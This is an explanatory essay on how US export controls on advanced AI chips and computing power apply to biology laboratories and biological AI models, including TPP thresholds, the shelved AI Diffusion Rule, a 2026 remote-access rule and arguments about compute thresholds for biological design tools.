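# How far export controls on AI chips and computing power reach into biology, and whether they should reach further

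## Why governments control chips, and what AI in biology runs on

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have used them for decades on weapons and on items with both civil and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, mainly to keep those chips out of China. A chip that can train a chatbot can also train a model of DNA, so controls on chips affect biology even if they weren't written with biology in mind. The size of the effect depends partly on the law and partly on how much computing biologists need.

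The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls, gave its official reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision of the 2022 controls. BIS argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. Its stated worry was China's military. Weapons of mass destruction ordinarily include biological weapons, but BIS's introduction to the rule did not single them out or mention genomics or drug discovery.

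### What an export licence is

An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. Most exports don't need one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which ones do, and BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts for an exporter to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

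The United States classifies controlled items in the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a control number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which help to determine which destinations need a licence. For most entries, the exporter checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control. An X in the cell means that the exporter needs a licence unless an exception in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies. The 2023 entry for 3A090 instead names groups of countries directly, and its reasons for control are regional stability and anti-terrorism. It does not list chemical and biological weapons, a separate reason in the EAR that covers items such as pathogens and fermenters.

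These controls depend on the item and its destination. BIS also controls conduct, and those controls apply to everything within the scope of the EAR, including items not on the list. BIS can bar dealings with a named person or company, or impose an end-use control, which requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item. For example, an ordinary laboratory freezer is on no control list, but its exporter needs a licence if they know it is bound for a biological weapons programme.

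The EAR can cover goods made outside the United States. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, may fall under them if the factory relied on American technology or software to make it. Published software and technology are mostly exempt, so the EAR may not cover AI models that developers put online for anyone to download.

### The argument for acting on computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as a power of ten, such as 10^24. Running the trained model on a new input is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this. An open-weight model is one whose developer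 has published the weights.

A government that wants to influence AI could act on the data, the algorithms, the people or the computing power ("compute"). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the most practical of these, because governments can detect, withhold and count it, and because very few firms make it.

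Clusters for training the largest AI models are easy to detect because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw tens of megawatts. Amazon announced one with 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022), and Sastry and colleagues estimate that it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A building like that needs permits and a large allocation of electricity, and it usually shows up in satellite images.

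Chips can be withheld because they are physical objects. Each chip can do only a limited amount of computation, and whoever has it in their building can cut off everyone else, including customers who rent it over the internet (remote access). Data and algorithms can't be withheld this way once they are published, because anyone can easily copy a file. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method, which was a mathematical idea.

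Chips are also easy to count, and each has a rated speed. Talent has no comparable unit. The closest measure for scientists is a citation count, which varies by field and favours older researchers.

As for the makers, Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, produces. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These shares are several years old now, and the paper's authors allow that the market could shift. They grade the inputs, and the trained model that comes out, like this:

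| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The "medium" rating for excluding people from a trained model seems too high once a developer has published the weights. The "high" rating for detecting compute applies to big clusters, since satellites can't detect a few dozen chips in a university basement. Even when a data centre is in plain view, an outside observer can't tell whether its customers are training a language model, folding proteins or running payroll. To find out, a government would need the owner to monitor the work and report it. Sastry and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they want governments to leave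 small-scale computing alone anyway, partly to protect privacy. They concede that specialised models that need little compute could still be dangerous, and would require measures other than compute governance.

Training a large model also takes many more chips than running a single copy of it, which may take a few dozen. Inference still accounts for most AI computing (Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent of its workload) because so many people use the models. Controlling chips therefore gives a government more control over who can train a large model, or serve one to millions of people, than over what one group does with weights it already has.

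### The assumption underneath

None of this would justify much unless compute affected what AI can do. The evidence that it does comes from "scaling laws", which researchers find by training models of different sizes on different amounts of data and measuring the loss, a score for how wrong the predictions are. For language models, the loss falls smoothly along a power law as compute, data and the number of weights increase. Developers have behaved as though they believe this. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch that put the growth in training compute for notable models at 350 million-fold over 13 years, a doubling about every six months.

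Lower loss only loosely predicts greater capability. A model's average error can fall steadily while its performance on a particular task hardly changes and then jumps. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed for a given level of ability drops from year to year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that cheap work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still think that, for general-purpose models, training compute is the best available first test of which ones deserve a regulator's attention, since a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can check it afterwards. But they describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they accept that some models trained with little compute could be seriously risky. Small protein-design models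 may be an example, but the scaling evidence from language models does not settle whether they are.

### Measuring a chip, and measuring a training run

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and neural networks consist mostly of this step. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. Bureau of Industry and Security staff give the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 4,800, the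 same as 300 trillion at 16 bits. In the 2023 rule, 4,800 is also the main threshold above which a chip falls under 3A090.

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Doubling 494.5 and multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit rate is twice as high and gives practically the same TPP. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. The headline speeds on Nvidia's data sheets are often double the ones used here, because they assume "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. BIS doesn't count the extra speed. The H100's predecessor, the A100, runs at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold.

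Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Exporters must state this total when they apply for a licence for AI hardware, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a mirror site, in August 2026.

TPP, which measures how fast a chip can run, is easy to confuse with training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. In Heim and Koessler's example, an A100 running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs a total of 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Slow chips can reach any total if a developer runs them for long enough or uses enough of them.

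A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. BIS's threshold of 4,800 applies to chips, while others apply to models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the models were trained primarily on biological sequence data.

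Those last two numbers differ by a factor of a thousand. A hundred H100s running at full rated speed would reach 10^23 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 32 years. Both would take longer in practice, because chips in real training runs perform well below their rating. A well-funded university could plausibly get a hundred H100s, but reaching 10^26 within a few months takes tens of thousands.

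### Biological models and general-purpose models

A biological AI model is one trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, is a genomic model, meaning one trained on DNA. It takes a string of the letters A, C, G and T and gives a probability for each possible next letter. It cannot explain its output or answer a question in English. A researcher can change one letter in a gene and see whether the model assigns the altered version a much lower probability, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. She can also let the model keep choosing letters to write a new stretch of DNA, which a laboratory then has to synthesise and test.

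A general-purpose model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a large model, trained mainly on text and code, that people can use for many tasks, including ones in biology. A user might ask why a cell culture keeps dying and get a written answer with likely causes, things to check and a revised protocol. The model's knowledge of biology comes from textbooks, papers and forum posts in its training data, which also covers subjects such as law and cooking.

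Biological and general-purpose models can help with different parts of the same job. A biological model may propose a new molecule, while a general-purpose model may help someone with less training to make and handle it. The boundary between the two is somewhat blurred. The training data for general-purpose models includes some DNA sequences, and a developer can connect a general-purpose model to a biological one to send it queries and interpret the results. Definitions therefore need qualifiers such as "mainly" and "primarily".

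Both kinds run on the same hardware. Nvidia doesn't sell a genomics version of the H100, and a chip's TPP is the same whatever it is used for. But the amount of hardware they need can differ enormously, so a control that stops one kind of developer may be only a minor obstacle for another.

### Covered in law, constrained in practice

An export control can cover a biological use in law without constraining it much in practice, and people who argue about export controls and biology often confuse the two. If a genomics institute in China wants to buy H100s, the exporter needs a licence, just as it would for a sale to a chatbot company, because the chip's classification does not depend on the buyer's purpose. But the licence requirement may hinder the institute very little if its model needs only a few dozen older chips that it already owns, or if it can rent time in a data centre abroad or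 download someone else's weights instead of training a model itself.

A rule that doesn't mention biology may still hold biologists back badly if it makes chips scarce across a country and the large AI companies buy up the supply. Finding out whether this has happened requires looking at what laboratories need, what they have, and what they have managed to build, because the text of the EAR wouldn't show it.

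## What the chip and computing rules cover, and when they reach a biology laboratory

For most of the history of these controls, BIS has based licence requirements on where a chip was going and who owned the buyer. Since November 2026 it has also considered how much computing power a foreign data centre rents to Chinese companies. What the customer computes rarely determines whether a licence is needed. A biology laboratory therefore has to check mostly where it is located, who owns it and who rents it computing power.

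### From 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send the most advanced chips to China. A Chinese company could still avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country. BIS closed this gap in 2023 by extending the requirement to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Export Administration Regulations list the 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the extended requirement took effect on 17 November 2023 and applies wherever the company operates.

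Suppose a sequencing company in Shenzhen has a laboratory in Denmark. Before the revision, an exporter could sell that laboratory H100s as it would to any Danish customer. Afterwards, the exporter needed a licence because the laboratory's parent company was in Shenzhen. An exporter also needs a licence to sell H100s to a Swiss drug company's laboratory in Shanghai, because the chips would be going to China.

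The revision did not settle whether a Chinese company could rent chips that it couldn't buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly include chips in a third country that a Chinese customer would use over the internet. Renting appeared to be allowed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served customers in China.

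In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for three tiers of countries. A low-volume exception would have let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That is far more than most biology laboratories would ever buy. The exception did not cover buyers in China, but a university in Brazil or India that wanted a hundred chips for genomics could probably have bought them without a licence.

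The Diffusion Rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, under control number 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the control applied to closed-weight models (those whose weights are kept private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS did not adopt the lower threshold for biology, 10^23, from Biden's executive order, which was still in force when the rule was published. A private DNA model trained with 10^25 operations would have been a hundred times over the executive order's threshold but at only a tenth of the level above which its weights needed an export licence.

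Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### Weapons, military intelligence and the May 2025 guidance

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk, interpreted them as a narrower effort aimed at China. One document warned companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US controls. Another advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power several thousand H100s, based on Sastry and colleagues' estimate of their power draw.

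The third document covered the training of AI models. BIS advised companies that they may need a licence to supply chips, or to support training on them, if they know that the resulting model is for a company from a restricted country and will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Weapons of mass destruction include biological weapons, so this guidance is the closest the chip rules come to controlling a biological use. If a cloud company in Singapore knows that its Chinese customer is training a protein model to make a toxin for a weapon, that purpose can trigger the licence requirement however few chips the customer uses.

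The word "know" makes the guidance hard to apply. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company can't avoid liability by ignoring the signs. But a cloud company usually sees that a customer is using 200 chips, but not much about what the customer is doing with them. Even if it could see that the work involved viral proteins, a vaccine developer's work might look much the same as a weapons programme's. The guidance lets BIS punish a company that ignored clear warnings, but it probably gives a cloud company very little reason to turn away an ordinary pharmaceutical customer.

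The Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the 2023 controls, so when it was shelved, exporters were unsure whether the licence requirement for restricted-country companies still stood. A year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that exporters should continue to seek licences. A Danish laboratory with a parent company in Shenzhen, for example, had needed a licence throughout.

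### The H200 and case-by-case review

The rules on which exports need a licence are separate from the policy BIS uses to decide whether to grant one. For advanced chips going to China, that policy had generally been a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed this for some chips, which must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read and write its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 is well over it, at about 36,000.

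BIS now judges an application case by case if it meets certain conditions. The exporter has to show that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. The buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers. These conditions are meant to protect American supply and keep chips from being diverted to the wrong users, and they are the same whether the chips will run a chatbot or analyse tumours.

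The volume cap could still affect biology indirectly. It limits total shipments to China, so a hospital or institute may have to compete for licensed chips with internet companies that order tens of thousands at a time. BIS did not reserve a share for medical or scientific buyers.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", but the chips are the same. BIS (2026) states in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

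The main change is a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or the servers that contain them, if the supplier knows that they are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. National Law Review works out how much hardware this is:

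| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Reaching the threshold would take 2,404 of the older A100 chips, and the number needed will keep falling as chips get faster unless BIS raises the threshold. The number of H100s needed is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have let a customer receive in a year, although that exception counted annual shipments, while the new control counts the computing power customers can access.

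TPP measures computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. On a plain reading, a laboratory that rents 800 H100s for a weekend to predict the structures of a large batch of proteins has access to more than the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A laboratory that rents 700 for a year stays below it, though it could perform about 160 times as many operations. At full rated speed, 757 H100s could do about 1.9 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, so sizeable training runs are possible below the threshold. Data centres will have to work out for themselves how to measure access when their customers change from hour to hour.

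Splitting chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the control, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Using an intermediary doesn't necessarily avoid the control either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it also applies where a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in the training, or merely provides such a company with models. If a Beijing drug company hires a Singapore contractor to train its protein model on rented chips, the contractor's computing can count towards the threshold.

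The control continues to apply after the chips have arrived. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips don't move. A Malaysian operator might lawfully install 2,000 H100s for local customers, sign up Chinese customers a year later, and need a licence once the Chinese customers' access passes the threshold. Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough. BIS does not expressly define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to mean the same threshold.

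#### What the data centre has to ask

A supplier can be liable if it knows of a prohibited use. Before a supplier ships chips to a foreign data centre, BIS therefore expects it to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

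For a biology company, this will mostly mean forms about ownership. The licence requirement depends on where the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located, so a Chinese minority investor alone doesn't make a Boston biotech company a restricted-country company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the covered group more broadly, including entities located in the restricted countries or controlled by people there. A cautious data centre operator may take the broader view and ask for more documents than the rule requires.

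It is also unclear whether the rule covers universities and hospitals, which do much of the world's genomic research but are not ordinarily called companies. The operative provision, as the law firms report it, refers to "companies" with headquarters in restricted countries, while BIS's preamble also uses the word "entity". A lawyer for a Chinese university could argue that the provision doesn't cover the university, but a data centre would be rash to rely on that argument, because BIS devotes so much of the rule to closing gaps.

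#### Five more countries, and no more weights control

The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that they will end up with prohibited users. This requirement applies from the first chip, whether or not computing power is rented out. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

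This part of the rule may apply to biologists who have no connection with China. A public health institute in Brazil that wants one server with eight H100s now appears to need a licence for it. Under the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, it could have used the low-volume exception, but BIS has removed that exception along with the rest of the framework. A small buyer in one of these five countries is therefore worse off than under the supposedly stricter Diffusion Rule as written. The institute can avoid needing a licence by renting computing power instead, because the limit on access applies only to restricted-country customers.

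BIS also deleted the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the weights entry, 4E091, among the provisions that the new rule removes. An American company can now send the weights of a private genomic model to a partner in Beijing without a licence under that entry, however much computing went into training it. It generally needs no other licence for the weights, although controls on weapons-related uses and on dealings with named companies still apply. Sending the chips that trained the model to Beijing does require a licence.

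### The one exemption by use

BIS made one exception based on what customers compute. The data-centre control doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The stated reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that a system qualifies only if it is built and used solely to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system designed or used to generate new content doesn't qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

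A biology laboratory would have trouble qualifying for this exemption. A hospital might use a model to rank a patient's mutations by how likely they are to cause disease, and a drug company might rank a million molecules before testing the best hundred, but mutations and untested molecules are not commercial products on offer to users. A model that writes new DNA or designs new proteins seems even further from the definition, because it generates content. An online pharmacy in Shanghai could claim the exemption for software that suggests vitamins to its customers, but not for a model that predicts how they will respond to a cancer drug. It also could not run both on the same exempt cluster, because the data centre must provide the computing power only for recommendations.

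The rule's summary and the opening of its preamble do not mention biology, medicine or scientific research. There, BIS raises concerns about weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft and "weaponized disinformation". WilmerHale calls the exemption for recommenders the rule's "one notable exception", so the rest of the rule probably contains no equivalent for hospitals.

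BIS's reason for exempting recommenders seems to fit much medical computing too. It's hard to see why a model that finds fractures in X-rays poses a greater threat to national security than one that chooses videos for hundreds of millions of people. A customer could switch chips rented for either purpose to something else overnight, and for recommenders BIS was content with a narrow definition and a report. BIS may have exempted recommenders simply because the business is large and the companies in it asked. An exemption for medicine would be harder to draft than one for recommenders, because medical biology overlaps with weapons-related biology.

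### A Shanghai hospital buys 64 H100s

Suppose a civilian hospital in Shanghai wants 64 H100s (eight servers) to analyse its patients' genomes. The exporter needs a licence, as it would for even a single H100 bound for China. The new threshold does not create an allowance for buyers in China, even though the order's total of about 1,013,000 TPP is less than a tenth of it. The threshold is for data centres outside the United States that serve restricted-country customers.

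The hospital's prospects are better than they were in 2025. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 and less memory bandwidth, so it falls within the limits for case-by-case review. BIS will consider the application on its merits if the exporter meets the conditions on American supply, volume and screening. The exporter has to tell BIS what the chips are for, and genomics presumably helps because it is a civilian medical purpose. That doesn't guarantee approval, and BIS has not promised to treat hospitals more favourably than other civilian buyers. If the hospital belonged to the Chinese military, other controls would apply and approval would be much harder to get.

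What the hospital faces, then, is delay, paperwork and an uncertain answer.

### A Beijing biotech firm rents 500 H100s in Malaysia

Suppose a biotech firm headquartered in Beijing wants to train a protein model on 500 H100s in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The chips have a combined TPP of 7,916,000, which is 66 per cent of the threshold. If the firm is the data centre's only restricted-country customer, the new control doesn't apply.

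The company may well not be the data centre's only Chinese customer, since data centres in the region grew partly by serving Chinese customers. If another Chinese company rents 300 H100s in the same building, the two together have access to about 12,666,000 TPP. The data centre then needs a licence only if BIS adds its restricted-country customers together, and law firms differ on whether it does. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the trigger as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", which suggests that BIS counts each company separately. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies within the IFR's scope receive" at a data centre, which suggests that BIS adds them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks that the rule is unclear on this point.

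BIS's own wording doesn't settle the question either. The summary refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of compute "to companies" headquartered in restricted countries, while the preamble's description of the control uses "an entity". A single total for all customers seems somewhat more natural, since the threshold is a property of the data centre, and counting customers separately would let an operator serve fifty Chinese companies at 700 H100s each without a licence. But a biotech firm well below 12,000,000 by itself could reasonably argue that it isn't the large-scale user BIS had in mind. Until BIS clarifies, most data centres will probably add up their customers' use to be safe, and the firm's access to computing would then depend on how many chips the data centre's other Chinese customers rent.

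#### The older test, and the small dedicated cluster

The firm must also consider the 2023 control on chips "for" restricted-country companies. BIS now interprets this as covering a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power, and it urges businesses that have broken the rule to report themselves. National Law Review points out that this interpretation makes some rentals illegal as far back as 2023, to the surprise of the companies involved. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS's legal authority to control rented computing at all is also disputed.

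The older test depends on share, and the law firms that describe it report no minimum size. A small cluster can therefore fail it while a much larger rental passes:

| The rental in Malaysia | More than 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 4,000 H100s, no other restricted-country customer | No (7.9 million) | No (12.5%) |
| 500 of 4,000 H100s, with 300 more rented to another Chinese company | Only if BIS adds customers together (12.7 million) | No |
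| 500 of 900 H100s | No (7.9 million) | Yes (56%) |
| All 64 H100s in a small dedicated facility | No (1.0 million) | Yes (100%) |

Taken literally, BIS's interpretation requires a licence for the 64 chips in the last row, which a supplier installed for one Chinese biotech firm, but not for the 500 in the first row. This result is strange if the purpose is to keep large amounts of computing power away from China, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to stop sham rentals, in which a Chinese company has someone else buy its chips.

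Much depends on what counts as the data centre. If the 64 chips sit in a locked cage in a building with thousands of others, the firm may be using all of the cage but only one per cent of the building. It also depends on what the supplier knew when it shipped the chips, since the 2023 control is about exports on behalf of a restricted-country company. A supplier that sold to an ordinary cloud business that later found one big Chinese customer is in a stronger position than one that built the cluster to that customer's order. A small dedicated cluster is at real risk under this test, and a biotech firm might well prefer one to protect its confidential data.

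#### The Malaysian operator's own licence

Malaysia is one of the five added countries, so the data centre may need a licence to receive the chips. If it belongs to a Malaysian company and is buying new H100s, the supplier needs a licence whoever the eventual customers are. If it belongs to an American company, the supplier can ship without that licence and report monthly, but the 12,000,000 TPP limit still applies. Chips already in Malaysia on 19 November 2026 don't need a destination licence to stay there.

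The duty to obtain a licence falls mainly on the supplier and the operator. The biotech firm is more likely to be refused, charged more or given a long questionnaire. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers must now warn recipients that switching to the restricted use later will require authorisation. An operator that has received this warning may decide that serving a biotech firm with 500 chips isn't worth the trouble.

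The firm can't avoid this by signing the contract through a Malaysian subsidiary, because the test applies to the ultimate parent. The Swiss drug company's laboratory in Shanghai could probably rent the same 500 chips without counting towards the threshold, because the company is headquartered in Switzerland. Under Jones Day's broader description, however, the laboratory would count because it is in Shanghai.

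### The same firm rents them in the United States

The new control doesn't apply if the Beijing firm rents its 500 H100s from a data centre in Virginia, and it wouldn't apply if the firm rented 5,000. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips that an American company installs in Virginia have not left the United States. An article in National Law Review supports this reading, citing BIS's references to the "foreign data center" and to data centres "outside of the United States". Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to operators at non-US data centres.

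BIS long advised cloud providers that selling computational capacity is not an export under the EAR, because the provider doesn't ship any "commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The November rule works around this by attaching conditions to chips that have left the country, but BIS can't do this for chips that never left. The American provider is still bound by the controls on helping weapons programmes and can't deal with a company that the government has specifically barred, though a law-abiding protein-design firm has no reason to run into either restriction.

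After training, the firm can download the model's weights to Beijing without a licence under 4E091, because the control on weights is gone. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have needed one only if training had used more than 10^26 operations, which would take 500 H100s more than six years at full rated speed.

The firm would have the same purpose, use the same chips and produce the same model in Virginia and Malaysia. In Beijing it would need a licence to buy even one of those chips. The hardware rules depend mostly on where the chips are, who owns the customer and how many chips are involved, rather than on what a biologist wants to do with them. They therefore restrict a Chinese laboratory most when it wants its own hardware or a small cluster to itself abroad, and much less when it rents part of a very large data centre, especially an American one.

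## The case for keeping controls to large-scale training

American chip rules depend almost not at all on what a biologist does with a chip, and some people think they should stay that way. Some of them support controls on the computing used to train the largest AI models but don't want those controls extended to anyone else. Others doubt that chip controls achieve much in any field. An AI governance researcher and an Nvidia lobbyist might therefore both oppose a new rule for biology but disagree about whether China should be able to buy a hundred thousand H100s.

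### A rule that only large developers notice

The cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to the compute it uses, which Heim and Koessler count as an advantage of compute thresholds. A developer that crosses a high threshold has already spent a great deal on buying or renting chips, and can usually afford to complete paperwork and test its model. A hospital that can't pay for such a run stays below the threshold, so it doesn't have to apply for an exemption, and officials don't have to decide whether its research is medical, military or both.

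Setting the threshold requires judging whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to regulate harmless ones. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, training the largest models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would apply only to new models with unknown abilities, but might miss a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious, and the most likely of their options to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

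They also want crossing a threshold to have limited consequences. The developer would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which precautions it has to keep. The EU's AI Act works somewhat like this, since a developer above 10^25 operations can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. With an export licence, BIS decides whether a buyer gets the chips before there is any model to test, so wrongly restricting a buyer harms it much more than requiring a notification would. That seems like a reason to set export thresholds higher than reporting thresholds.

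By this standard, current American law is only partly narrow. The limit for foreign data centres does not affect most laboratories, but the licence requirement for chips going to China has no minimum.

### Why biology fits a compute threshold badly

Heim and Koessler ask whether more training compute reliably makes models in a particular field riskier, and how many developers a threshold written for that field would cover. The threshold would cover the wrong models if compute and risk are only loosely related, and nobody could supervise all the laboratories it covers if thousands can reach it.

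They describe their thoughts on biology as initial and uncertain. They treat specialised tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, separately from large models trained on a lot of biological sequence data, such as the protein model ESM3. For the specialised tools, research on scaling laws is thin, data quality matters much more than for general-purpose models, and training takes about a hundred times less compute. A threshold low enough to matter would therefore cover many developers. They think a threshold could make sense for the large sequence models, though research on how these scale is just as scarce. They are more open to thresholds for biological models than people sometimes suggest, especially for genomic models like Evo 2, which resemble ESM3 more than AlphaFold 2.

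In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) accept compute controls for frontier language models, partly because such controls spare developers with less money. But they call compute governance "an impractical choice" for most biological design tools, their name for biological AI models that can help with design. Their example is RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program that predicts how proteins fold, which its developers trained on eight Nvidia V100 chips in four weeks. Moulange and colleagues estimate that this took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations and would have cost about $10,000 at cloud prices in September 2023. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent about $63 million on training GPT-4.

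The threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models in President Biden's executive order was about 270 times too high to cover RoseTTAFold. A threshold of 10^20 would be low enough, but a single H100 at full rated speed performs that many operations in about 28 hours. A biological model trained on one rented chip over a weekend could exceed it, so the rule could reach crop breeders, vaccine researchers and graduate students. Restricting the chips wouldn't work much better, because the restriction would have to extend to the V100, which dates from 2017 and has a TPP of about 2,000, less than half of the main threshold for 3A090.

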